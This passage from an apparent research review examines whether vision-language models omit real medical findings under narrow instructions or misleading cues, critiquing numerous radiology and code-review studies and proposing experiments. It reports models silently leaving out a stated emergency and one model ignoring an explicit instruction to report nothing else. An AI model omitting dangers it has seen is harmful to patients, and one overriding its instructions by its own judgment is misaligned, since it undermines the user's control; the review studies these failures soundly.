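A star pasted on an X-ray is also a poor substitute for disease. Shin ran a pilot on unaltered chest X-rays, in which one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but didn't mention it when asked to count ribs. He could not measure the effect reliably, because the judges disagreed about open-ended clinical findings and the models refused some of the requests.

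### How much the answer covers

To find out what triggers the omissions, Shin took 24 of the text scenarios and varied the number of questions about the nodule from zero to three. With no questions, the models reported the emergency every time. With one question, the reporting rate fell close to zero. More questions did not lower it further, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 0% with one question to 88% with three. The OpenAI models never reported the emergency when there was at least one question.

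Answers averaged 189 characters with one question, 435 with two, 1,046 with three, and 1,770 with none. Shin concludes that output scope, meaning how much the model sets out to cover, matters more than the number of questions. The evidence is incomplete because he lengthened the answers by adding questions, so the number of questions and the output scope changed together. The OpenAI models also kept omitting the emergency as the questions increased, so a lack of room can't be the whole explanation. A better test would fix the answer's length and vary only what the model has to write about.

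Output scope could be one reason a false finding displaces a true one. A model that settles on a short answer about a single problem might report an invented problem instead of the real one. Shin did not test this, since he never gave the models a false finding.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Shin ran the 24 scenarios on three flagship models of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the emergency in at most 9% of cases under either narrow instruction, and OpenAI's GPT-5 never reported it. The GPT-5 result rests on only 9 cases for the work-up instruction and 21 for the instruction to report only the nodule, because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer.

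Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, reported the emergency in 83% to 96% of cases. One of its answers described the emergency as something it "can't ethically ignore". It still reported the emergency in 96% of cases when Shin then told it that mentioning any other finding or safety caveat would count as failing the task. He suggests that developers differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers when they train their models. Testing this would require access to the training methods.

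### Obedience and inattention

Shin does not think that following instructions excuses these omissions, because instructions cause inattention in people too. Besides the gorilla experiment, he cites two studies of doctors. In one, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked to rule out melanoma. In the other, neuroradiologists on a routine read overlooked brain lesions that readers found in the same images when told to look for them.

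This is a good argument about safety. A doctor who asks for a nodule work-up would also want to know about a tension pneumothorax, and it makes little difference to the patient whether the model missed it or left it out as off-topic.

The argument that models and people make the same kind of mistake is weaker. The gorilla experimenters asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, and about half had not. Shin never asked a model that had omitted the emergency whether the scenario contained anything else. That test would also be imperfect, because the model could reread the scenario. But the emergency was there in plain words, and the same models reported it almost every time under the open instruction, so they most likely processed it and left it out.

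Obedience doesn't fully explain the results either. Shin also wrote 36 driving scenarios in which he asked for the status of the vehicle ahead while something dangerous happened nearby, such as a child entering the road. The four original models mentioned the danger in 58% to 97% of these. When he told them to mention nothing else, they still did so in 8% to 33%, whereas in the radiology scenarios they never did. Shin attributes the difference to how striking the dangers are, but reporting a vehicle's status is also less demanding than giving a detailed work-up. The text results show most clearly that some models are more willing than others to depart from an instruction in order to report a danger.

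### Adding a second model to check the first

As a remedy, Shin also tried giving each of GPT-4o mini's reports on the nodule and the original scenario to a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asking it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. GPT-4o mini had omitted the emergency in all 24 scenarios, and Claude caught the omission every time.

A critic that always complains would get the same score, so Shin ran the critic on 24 matched scenarios with no emergency. It raised a false alert in three of them (12%). In one, it disputed the report's classification of the nodule and its recommended follow-up. In the other two, it complained that the report had left out reassuring statements, such as that something was stable. It did not invent an acute finding in any of the three.

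These rates are uncertain because there were so few cases. Three false alerts in 24 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 32%, and a critic that misses one omission in ten would still catch all 24 about 8% of the time. The critic's task was also easy, because it could read the emergency in the scenario and its instruction was in effect another open instruction. The result shows that a second request can undo the effect of a narrow first one, but a critic that has to find the omitted abnormality in a scan could miss it too.

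### Counting every target

If narrow requests cause omissions, asking for every target should prevent them. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested this with 300 displays, each containing 8, 16 or 32 black letters, of which one to four were Ts and the rest Ls. The prompt asked how many Ts there were and required a single number. If models missed further targets after finding one, as people tend to, they should have counted too few.

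Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact number of Ts in 96.7% of displays, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 99.3%. Neither model's errors leaned significantly towards counting too few or too many, though Claude's leaned slightly towards too many in the most crowded displays. The models also showed no sign of giving up early. They wrote more reasoning text as the numbers of Ts and other letters grew, and GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per display in the most crowded ones.

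This is good evidence that finding one target does not automatically stop a model from finding the next. But a counting prompt can't show what a model would do when writing a report. The prompt describes the targets and implies that there may be several, and an answer is wrong if it misses any of them. When writing a report, a model has to decide on its own what to look for, what to mention and when to stop.

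The letter task also lacked the conditions in which people do worst. All the Ts were identical and equally visible. People miss more second targets when these differ from the first, and the forest experiment measured how often a faint face was missed beside a conspicuous one. Wick collected no human data, and people with unlimited time might also have counted up to four Ts almost perfectly. A correct total doesn't prove that the model found every T, because a missed T and an L mistaken for a T would cancel out.

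A model's total can also disagree with its own list. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to list the shapes in crowded scenes and count each kind. In one scene, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes correctly, but the totals in the same answer added up to 188. It wrote a perfect list for 20 of the 50 scenes and gave wrong totals in 19 of those. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists, all with wrong totals. These scenes were far more crowded than Wick's, so the results give little reason to doubt Wick's result, but they show that a model's count is a poor substitute for checking which findings it lists.

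### Several different flaws in one file

In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find security flaws of different kinds in code. They had a language model plant one, three, five or nine flaws in real program files, then asked five models to name every type of flaw in each file from a list of 25. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, 62% with three, 54% with five and 46% with nine. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 90% to 30% over the same range.

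As the number of flaws per file rose, Llama found more of them but a smaller share. Its percentages correspond to about 0.9, 1.9, 2.7 and 4.2 flaws found per file, so it did not stop at a fixed number, although the researchers describe the pattern as models giving up after finding a few flaws.

The drop may also be partly an artefact. The study reports no check that the planting model inserted every intended flaw. If it inserted only six of the nine, a perfect reader would score 67%. Files with nine flaws must also contain types that suit the program less well, and these may be harder to recognise. Human studies had a similar problem when the second targets were harder than the first. A fairer comparison would measure detection of the same flaw with and without the others.

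Other features of the results call for caution. In Python the trend mostly went the other way, with Llama rising from 51% for one flaw to 59% for nine. Mistral Small 3.2's Python figures match its C figures to the last decimal place, which suggests a copying error. Precision was close to 100% almost everywhere, which is surprising because the files came from GitHub and probably had some flaws of their own.

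Newer models still have trouble producing complete lists. In *PyMETA* (2026), a test on errors in students' code, none of four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave exactly the right set of errors more than half the time. But an answer also counts as wrong if it lists an extra error, so the score doesn't measure omissions separately.

### A second real abnormality

*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the closest medical test from that year, paired two images instead of adding a finding to one. For each of 40 conditions, it used a real chest X-ray that fitted the condition and two generated photographs of the same imaginary patient. The matched photograph showed a sign of the same disease, such as crusted chickenpox blisters for an X-ray suggesting chickenpox pneumonia. The mismatched one showed something similar but usually harmless, such as acne. Three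 models described each photograph alone and then beside the X-ray.

| Model | Matched photographs with a missed sign, alone → with X-ray | Mismatched photographs with an invented sign, alone → with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.5% → 12.5% | 25% → 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% → 2.5% | 37.5% → 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.5% → 2.5% | 35% → 45% |

In the matched pairs, a second real abnormality made the models miss fewer signs, the opposite of what satisfaction of search would predict. Across the three models, the number of photographs with a missed sign fell from 18 to 7 out of 120 (P = .003). In the mismatched pairs, the models invented more signs but did not miss more. The lack of extra misses is weak evidence against displacement, because most mismatched photographs had no important sign to miss.

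The two changes may have the same cause. An X-ray that points to a disease may make a model readier to report other signs of that disease, whether or not they are there. A rough check is to count reports of a sign in matched photographs as hits and invented signs in mismatched ones as false alarms. Across the three models, adding the X-ray raised hits from 85% to 94% and false alarms from 33% to 49%. Sensitivity (d′) therefore barely changed, from about 1.5 to 1.6, while the threshold for reporting a sign (c) fell from about −0.3 to −0.8. The models could tell whether a sign was present about as well as before, but they were much readier to report one. In Berbaum's 2015 experiment, by contrast, an added nodule made radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

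One example comes closer to displacement because a false description replaced a true one. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, when it had only the photograph, but called the same mark bruising when it also had an X-ray that suggested an injury. The study did not count this as a miss because its judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, ignored harmless features. However, the model misread a single mark rather than inventing one finding and dropping another.

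The prompt also made omissions less likely by requiring separate sections for the X-ray and the photograph, so findings from one did not take up space needed for the other. Banerjee and colleagues scored only the photograph section, so they did not measure whether the photographs made the models miss anything on the X-rays.

Chest X-ray classifiers, which score each abnormality separately instead of writing a report, show a similar tendency to over-report. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one abnormality at a time to normal X-rays, then ran four existing classifiers on the results. The scores for other abnormalities generally went up. For example, adding a lung mass raised one classifier's scores for every other abnormality by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these increases were probably correct, because the generator often also enlarged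 the heart. Because the original X-rays were normal, the experiment could not show whether a classifier would stop detecting an abnormality that was already there.

A classifier that Cooke and colleagues trained themselves did show something like suppression. Its training data included many generated X-rays with only one added abnormality each, and it learned to score other abnormalities too low when one was present. Models trained on data in which findings rarely occur together might therefore learn to drop findings. The researchers describe the effect as slight and suggest adding several abnormalities to the same training image to prevent it.

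No published test from 2026 appears to add a second real or realistic abnormality to a scan and measure whether a vision-language model or a classifier still detects the first. Existing tools make such a test possible. The image editor in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) made valid insertions in 1,136 of 1,200 attempts (94.7%), including 218 of 232 attempts to add a collapsed lung. A researcher could add a collapsed lung to X-rays that already show fluid around the lungs, then ask a model for a full report on the original and edited versions. The test would also need harmless edits of the same size and X-rays without fluid as controls.

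## Experiments that add a false or misleading cue to a model's input

If a false finding can replace a true one, adding a false cue should make a model drop findings it reports correctly without the cue. Researchers published several experiments roughly like this in 2026. Misleading cues often made models add false findings or abandon correct answers. But in most experiments a model could give only one answer, so any wrong answer had to replace the right one. Where models could report several findings, the researchers published averages and did not count the individual true findings that models dropped.

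### Misleading notes, histories and arrows

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) asked ten vision-language models to pick the finding on each of 240 chest X-rays from a list of 12 labels. The models first saw the image alone, then with extra material. This material came in an accurate version and a misleading version that suggested a particular wrong label. For example, a preliminary note either summarised the patient's actual report or named a plausible condition the patient did not have. The researchers counted how many X-rays each model labelled correctly from the image alone but got wrong with the extra material.

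| Added material | Correct answers lost, accurate version | Correct answers lost, misleading version | Share of the misleading version's losses that went to the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

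Misleading text usually moved the models towards the label it suggested, while misleading images mostly changed their answers without strongly favouring the suggested label. A model choosing at random among the 11 wrong labels would pick the suggested one about 9% of the time, and the rates for the misplaced arrow and the other patient's X-ray were not much higher.

The accurate versions serve as a control because they show how often an answer changes when anything is added. The models lost 42.4% of their correct answers when an arrow pointed at the real abnormality, so misplacing the arrow added only about 19 points to the loss. The gap between the false and accurate preliminary notes is 65 points, but it combines the harm from the false note with the help from the accurate one, which practically revealed the answer.

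Many of the correct answers that the models lost were probably lucky guesses. Given only the image, the models were right on 8.3% to 35.8% of X-rays, and random guessing among 12 labels would be right on 8.3%. If GPT-5.5, which scored 30.4%, either knew the answer or guessed at random, about a fifth of its correct answers were luck. Guesses change easily when the prompt changes. Each model also ran only once per condition, so the results don't show how many answers would have changed on a rerun with the same prompt.

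The larger problem for our question is that the answer format allowed only one finding. A model that detected fluid around the lungs and was also misled by a false note about pneumonia had to leave one out. Lee and colleagues also selected X-rays with one abnormality or none. When the correct answer was "no finding", a model that switched to a disease invented a finding rather than missing one. The results therefore show that false text can suppress a correct answer, but not whether a model writing a full report would have kept the true finding and added the false one.

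In a pilot, GPT-5.5 made fewer switches when the prompt warned it that the text and image might conflict.

Other work confirms that models rely heavily on text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), replacing the image while keeping the original text lowered the accuracy of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, only from 0.76 to 0.72. Misleading text lowered it far more. A model that relies on text this much may provide little information about the image when the text is wrong. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from answers that the model gave without any text.

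*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) found the same dependence across 1,014 medical cases. The models' accuracy rose steadily as they received more informative text, while people's reading of the images did not improve. This result does not measure how much accuracy models lose when the description is misleading.

A patient's history can mislead a model even when it is true. *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* describes a 15-year-old boy who had injured his leg the day before his scan. He had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, but the model diagnosed a fracture through the growth plate. Displacement would produce this kind of error, in which an invented fracture replaces a real tumour. But the researchers picked the case to illustrate a type of error, and a single case can't show whether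 the model would have found the tumour without the history.

### Reports from other patients

A common way to improve AI-written radiology reports is to search an archive for similar X-rays and put their reports into the prompt. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 chest X-rays from 27 patients, using LLaVA-1.5, a small general-purpose model then about three years old.

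The model wrote three reports on each X-ray. It wrote one from the image alone, another from the image plus the reports on the three most similar X-rays from other patients, and a third from the image plus reports that the researchers had chosen because they shared no disease with the patient. A program called CheXbert then converted each report into 14 labels and compared it with the radiologist's report.

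| Reports added to the prompt | Share with any invented finding | Share with an invented finding that also appears in the added reports | Omission | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.201 |
| From similar X-rays | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.402 |
| Mismatched | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.043 |

The 0.00 is true by definition, since nothing had been added. Idoko and colleagues therefore checked how many image-only reports happened to contain an invented finding that was also in the reports the model could have been given. 18% did, so coincidence explains only a small part of the 0.76 and 0.98.

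The model largely copied from the reports on similar X-rays that were added to its input. Of the reports it wrote with this help, 95% contained a run of at least eight words that was in the added reports but not in the radiologist's. It also copied details that could only belong to another patient, including a missing right breast. The search for similar X-rays often supplied false findings, because images resemble each other mainly in anatomy and in how they were taken. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no disease, the search returned at least one report of disease.

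Omissions hardly changed while the share of reports with an invented finding rose from about a third to nearly all, which seems like good evidence against displacement. However, Idoko and colleagues never define omission, and they give the image-only figure as 0.86 elsewhere in the paper.

Omission can have its natural meaning, the share of real findings missed, only if the omission and F1 scores average over cases in different ways. Otherwise, the omission score with similar reports added would mean a recall of 0.26, and an F1 of 0.402 would then require a precision of about 0.89. Four in five of the model's reports in that condition contained an invented finding, so the average X-ray would need more than 20 real findings to reach that precision, but the list has only 14 labels.

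Omission could instead be the share of reports that miss at least one real finding. It should then be no higher than 0.72, because 28 of the X-rays had no disease to miss, unless the researchers also counted medical devices such as catheters, which are among CheXbert's labels. This seems the most likely explanation. It would also account for omission falling by only six points even though the similar reports helped the model recover a real finding in 55 of the 100 cases, since a report that recovers one finding but still misses another counts as an omission before and after. A report that already misses one finding can also drop a second without changing the score, so a flat omission rate may hide real losses.

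Invented findings also lower F1, so the fall from 0.201 to 0.043 doesn't by itself show that the model dropped real findings. Suppose the 100 X-rays have 150 real findings in total, and the image-only reports contain 22 of these plus 47 invented ones, which gives an F1 of 0.201. F1 falls to 0.043 if the mismatched reports lead the model to state only 12 real findings and 400 invented ones, but also if the model keeps all 22 real findings and states 850 invented ones.

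The version with 850 would mean more than eight invented findings per report, which is implausible because three reports from similar X-rays together contained an average of only 2.2 findings that the patient did not have. So LLaVA-1.5 probably did lose some true findings, but we can't work out how many from F1.

Even if we knew how many true findings were lost, that would not show that false findings displaced them. A model that copies another patient's report instead of describing the image will add false findings and lose true ones at the same time, without either causing the other. Testing whether losses go with invented findings would also require a fair number of reports without invented findings, and only two of the 100 mismatched reports have none.

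The choice of model also makes losses hard to see. In the invented example, the model starts by missing 128 of the 150 findings, or 85%. If it then lost half of the 22 it had found, it would miss 93%. A similar loss would be obvious in a model that found most of the abnormalities from the image alone, because its miss rate would rise far more.

### Hints about where to look

Some cues direct a model to part of an image without naming a finding. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to trace the areas they were examining while they talked through chest X-rays. The researchers then wrote typical search paths into a model's prompt as text, or random positions as a control. They tested MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model from Alibaba, on 300 X-rays.

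The paths helped most on X-rays with disease where a model had found nothing correct. In these cases, a narrow search path let Qwen recover missed findings 70% of the time and MedGemma 76%, compared with 12% and 41% for random positions. Where a model had already found something, the radiologists' paths added 0.6 to 0.9 correct findings per image, along with 0.4 to 1.2 false ones. On normal X-rays that a model had read correctly, they added 0.3 to 1.2 false findings.

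The results again don't show how many correct findings were lost, because they give only the net change. A gain of 0.6 per image could mean six new findings in ten images and no losses, or eight new findings and two losses. On X-rays where a model had already found something, true and false findings rose together on average. This looks like a greater readiness to report, as in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment pairing photographs with X-rays, whereas displacement predicts the opposite. Greater readiness can't be the whole explanation, because on X-rays where a model had found nothing correct, the paths recovered true findings while false ones fell by 1.2 to 2.0 per image.

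Some of the change may have nothing to do with the hints. Random positions lowered the number of false findings per image by 0.7 and 0.3 on normal X-rays that the models had got wrong, and raised it by 0.8 and 0.6 on those they had got right. Sorting cases by a model's first answer and then rerunning the model without hints would produce the same pattern. Without such a rerun, we can't tell how many of the extra false findings the hints caused.

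Even a completely accurate cue can make a model lose correct answers. In *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) marked the region relevant to each question with a mask based on expert annotations. On one set of chest X-ray questions, the mask corrected a fine-tuned Qwen model's answer to 8.1% of questions and turned a right answer into a wrong one for 5.7%. The masks helped more often than a control in which the model chose between two answers it had given without a mask, so the corrections were not just random variation. However, each question had a single answer, and the researchers did not count invented or missed findings separately.

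The way a mask is drawn also affects accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 the same masks in different styles. Showing the region's size with measuring marks instead of shading the region raised accuracy by 14.7 points on the chest X-rays but lowered it by 6 points on images of bowel polyps. Since the marked region was identical, part of a visual cue's effect must come from its appearance. An experiment on false visual cues therefore needs a control mark that looks the same but doesn't suggest an answer.

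Huang and colleagues also tested a remedy that keeps the answer the model gave without the mask. When this differs from the answer it gave with the mask, a trained critic chooses between them. Across three sets of questions, this reduced the average share of right answers turned wrong from 6.0% to 3.7%. The critic needed training on cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. Prompting a model to act as critic without this training lowered accuracy on all four sets where they tried it.

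*Med-R²* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on helpful, neutral and misleading versions of multiple-choice questions about CT and MRI scans. When asked whether a scan was abnormal, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 88.4% of the time with the helpful version, 44.2% with the neutral one and 27.1% with the misleading one. If the neutral and misleading versions used the same scans, the misleading version made GPT-5.2 miss at least 17% of the questions after it had answered them correctly in the neutral version. The study reports only overall accuracy, not how many individual answers changed. Not every model followed this pattern. GPT-4o scored 41.0% with the helpful version and 51.0% with the misleading one.

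Other questions in the set asked models to choose which of several coloured boxes contained an abnormality. Misleading wording lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy only from 34.1% to 30.2%, but its accuracy was already low. The accuracy of the best model on this task, the medical model Hulu-Med-14B, fell from 68.9% to 48.9%. Ma and colleagues also added noise and motion blur to some scans to test whether models could judge image quality. Those results therefore don't show whether an artefact makes a model miss disease.

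### A report that something is missing

A false cue can also deny a finding that is present. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *MissingBench-Verified*, using photographs of everyday objects. They removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from the object in each of 452 photographs and asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models noticed that it was missing in only 40% to 70% of the edited photographs. The researchers then gave the models a made-up report that an object detector had not detected the part.

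Luo and colleagues gave the models this report only with the edited photographs, where it was true. With the original photographs it would have been false, and that would have been a good test of suppression. The models recognised the part in 94% to 100% of the originals, so a false report could have changed many correct answers. How often a false denial makes a model drop something it can see has not been measured.

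On the edited photographs, showing a model the report after its first answer changed between 25 and 140 answers per model from wrong to right, and between 0 and 10 from right to wrong. Because the report was true, a false cue can't explain the changes from right to wrong. The models kept 44% to 85% of their original errors despite the report, so text does not always override a model's reading of the image.

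We can't tell whether the report helped the models detect that a part was missing or only made them more likely to say so. Separating these effects requires results on the original photographs, as another comparison in the same study shows. Luo and colleagues told a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, that it was a careful visual inspector and should work step by step. It then identified the missing part in 45.6% of edited photographs, up from 29.4%, but also wrongly called the part missing in 7.5% of the originals, up from about 2.9%. These rates give a d′ of 1.35 with the ordinary prompt and 1.33 with the new one, so the model got no better at telling the photographs apart. The threshold c fell from 1.22 to 0.77, which means the model became more likely to call a part missing whether or not it was. The detector report could have had the same effect.

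### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use a model that finds most abnormalities and let it list every finding. The researcher would collect X-rays with at least two real abnormalities, run the model on each image several times without a cue, and count only the findings it reports nearly every time. This would remove most of the lucky guesses that complicate Lee's results.

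The model would then read every X-ray three more times, once with a false note, once with a neutral note of the same length and once with no note. The researcher should choose the false finding at random from a list. In Lee's experiment, a radiologist instead chose a plausible wrong label for each image, and a wrong label may be most plausible where the true finding is already hard to recognise.

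The experiment should measure whether the model drops findings unrelated to the false note. For example, if the note mentions a rib fracture that isn't there, the researcher should check whether the report still mentions fluid around the lungs. A false note about pneumonia would be a worse choice, because the model might mistake the shadow cast by the fluid for pneumonia. It would then be mislabeling a finding rather than dropping it, as when GPT-6 Astra called a birthmark a bruise. X-rays without fluid would again serve as controls.

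An experiment needs fewer cases when the effect is large. In the worked example at the start, the model lost 7.5% of its findings on a plain rerun and 20% with the cue. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 115 findings in each of two separate groups. If the cue raised losses only to 12.5%, each group would need about 560. Using the same X-rays in every condition should reduce both numbers.

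A clear result would still establish only suppression, because the false note is in the prompt whether or not the model repeats it. Testing for displacement also requires the design described earlier, in which the researcher begins a random half of the model's answers with the false finding. Using this design both with and without the note would separate the two effects. If the model omits the fluid more often after the written-in fracture even when there is no note, the false finding is displacing the true one. If it omits the fluid only when the note is present, however the answer begins, the cue alone is causing the omission.

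## Studies of findings that models encode but do not report

The experiments so far compared only what models wrote, which usually can't show whether a model detected a finding it left out. Researchers can also look for the finding in the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between receiving a scan and producing text. The perception–report gap is how many more findings researchers can recover from those states than appear in the reports.

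Three studies from autumn 2026 found that models that report on chest CT scans encode findings they do not report. Much of this gap seems to come from how readily the models commit to a finding. None of the studies counted how many true findings a model drops when a false one is added, although one came close.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on another model's internal states. To build a probe for fluid around the lungs, the researcher runs the model on thousands of scans and saves its state at one layer (one of its successive processing steps). The probe learns to predict from that state whether the patient had fluid, while the model stays unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new patients, including some whose fluid the model did not report. If the probe detects the fluid in those cases, the model's state contained information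 about the fluid.

That is a fairly weak result. The scan also contains information about the fluid, and a powerful enough classifier could find it there without the model. A probe may also rely on something that only tends to accompany the finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, points out that later layers may never use what a probe can read. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many different probes can reach the same accuracy by relying on different patterns in the state. Accuracy therefore doesn't show which pattern the model uses, if any.

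A triage study shows how a probe can make a gap look larger than it is. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model. The model flagged 45.1% of the 144 hazardous cases, while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an ROC area of 0.982. The researchers call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but an ROC area and a hit rate are different quantities. The hit rate also rose to 72.9% when a better program interpreted the model's free-text answers. The probe may partly have learned where the cases came from, because a doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would have an ROC area of about 0.83.

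To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read from its internal states, researchers have to change those states and see whether the answer changes. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) did this with questions about diagrams. Overwriting the states from which a probe could read the answer lowered accuracy by 14.9 to 21.7 points more than overwriting the same number of random states, so the model was using at least some of that information.

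*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports the opposite for three small models that answered yes or no about objects in photographs. In 68% to 91% of their errors, at least one middle layer favoured the correct answer. Replacing the state with one from another question that the model had answered correctly almost never corrected the error. But the replacement always came from a question with the opposite correct answer, so a state that controlled the answer would have reinforced the error. The test therefore had little chance of detecting the state's influence.

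### Asking about each finding

Researchers can avoid probes by asking the model about each finding. In *Decompose and Describe*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models separate yes-or-no questions about 18 findings on chest CT scans, then asked for full reports on the same scans. One model, HuluMed-7B, identified an average of 87.2% of the real findings when asked, but mentioned only 15.4% in its reports. All five models had a higher F1 score when asked about each finding than when writing reports.

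The questions also made HuluMed-7B more likely to say yes, and its precision was 33.4% when asked, compared with 52.5% in its reports. F1 doesn't correct for this tendency. Given how often the 18 findings occur in this dataset, a model that always answered yes would have an average F1 of about 0.31. CT-CHAT, another of the five, scored 0.314 when asked and 0.178 in its reports, so answering yes indiscriminately could explain the whole difference. HuluMed-7B (0.463) and RadSight-8B (0.497) scored well above 0.31 when asked, so they could evidently recognise findings that they left out of their reports.

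### Deciding before writing

Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026), in *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*, separated a model's ability to recognise findings from its tendency to report them. They adapted Qwen3-VL-8B to read a CT scan like a video, one slice after another. They trained it on 47,118 scans and tested it on 3,002 scans from 1,304 other patients. A program checked each report for 18 findings, and the researchers averaged F1 over the findings.

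The first version of the model wrote reports directly from scans and scored 0.393. The researchers also trained a probe, which they call a readout, on the model's visual tokens. These are the lists of numbers that the image-processing part passes to the text-writing part. With thresholds fitted on other patients, the readout scored 0.603.

The readout might have scored higher just because it flagged more findings, so the researchers ran a second comparison in which it flagged each finding in exactly as many scans as the reports did. It then scored 0.476. About 0.08 of the total gap of 0.210 came from identifying the right scans more often, and about 0.13 came from flagging more findings.

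They trained two further versions of the model. One wrote a structured list of findings, with locations and short pieces of evidence, before writing the report. The other, the "decision-first" model, first answered yes or no for each of the 18 findings, then wrote the list and the report.

| What the model writes first | F1 of reports | F1 of readout, same reporting rate | F1 of readout, fitted thresholds |
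|---|---|---|---|
| The report itself | 0.393 | 0.476 | 0.603 |
| A list of findings | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.614 |
| Yes-or-no answers, then the list | 0.628 | 0.627 | 0.628 |

The decision-first model's reports did as well as its readout, so the measured gap had closed. The reports still contained many errors, with an average recall of about 0.71 and precision of about 0.57 over the 18 findings. The model also reported little about where findings were. When it correctly reported a finding that the radiologist had placed on one side of the body, it described the finding as on both sides in 51% of 901 cases. The checklist did not help with findings it left out. In one case the model reported all four listed findings but missed a fatty liver and described the upper abdomen as normal.

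The decision-first model had two new features, the checklist and a training penalty that counted a missed finding as 1.2 to 5.4 times as bad as an invented one, depending on the finding. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues took one model that wrote a list first and trained four copies of it a little further. In the copies without a checklist, they applied the extra weight to the names of findings in the list.

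| Checklist | Extra weight on positive findings | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.594 |
| No | Yes | 0.539 | 0.504 | 0.604 |
| Yes | No | 0.505 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.592 | 0.556 | 0.664 |

The checklist alone made the model omit more findings. Without the extra weight, the model answers yes only when it judges a finding more likely than not, and rare findings seldom reach that level. The extra weight alone hardly changed F1. Only using both together improved both precision and recall.

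The probabilities behind the yes-or-no answers show that the unweighted model left out many findings because its threshold was too strict. It had almost the same information about the findings as the weighted model. The two models, both with checklists, ranked scans about equally well, with average ROC areas less than 0.002 apart. At the default threshold, the unweighted model's answers scored 0.508 and the weighted model's scored 0.609. With thresholds fitted afterwards, they would have scored 0.610 and 0.614. This is clearer evidence of detecting without reporting than a probe can give, because the probabilities belong to the model's own answers.

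### Editing one answer

Lee and colleagues tested whether reports agree with the checklist only because both depend on the same scan. They changed a single checklist answer and let the model continue from there with the scan unchanged. The report included the finding in 92% of cases when they changed a no to a yes, and in only 5.4% when they changed a yes to a no. The answers therefore control whether the report includes a finding.

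In one of these cases, the scan had no lung nodules, and the original report correctly said so. After the researchers changed the answer to yes, the new report described small nodules in both lungs.

This is very close to the test of displacement proposed earlier, because the researchers imposed the false finding themselves and put no misleading cue in the prompt. However, they give no count of how often the other findings stayed in the report. In the one relevant example they show, they changed the answer for calcified arteries to no, and the report still mentioned calcification in the coronary arteries. But they chose that example from cases where the coronary finding remained, and the edit removed a finding instead of adding a false one.

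The missing count should be easy to produce, because the program that checks for the edited finding also checks for the other 17. Second readings of unchanged scans provide a baseline for ordinary variation. In those readings, the model dropped between 0% and 3.9% of the findings it had correctly reported the first time, depending on the finding.

However, a low count would not rule out displacement. The report follows the checklist answers so closely that if the other 17 stayed in place after the edit, their findings would probably stay in the report too. A harder test would impose the false yes early in the checklist and let the model produce the remaining answers itself.

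Another of their experiments suggests that few findings are lost when the model writes the report from its list. When the researchers corrected a list-first model's list to match the radiologist's findings, the F1 of its reports rose from 0.54 to 0.96. If false findings do displace true ones in these models, they probably do so while the model is choosing what to include.

### A list of findings as a cue

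Lee's study read the findings from visual tokens, which the model computes before its language part begins. *SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced findings through the language part of several other CT reporting models. In the model it studied most closely, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the average ROC area for the 18 findings was 0.848 going into the language part, stayed between 0.839 and 0.848 at every layer probed, and fell to 0.739 in the finished report.

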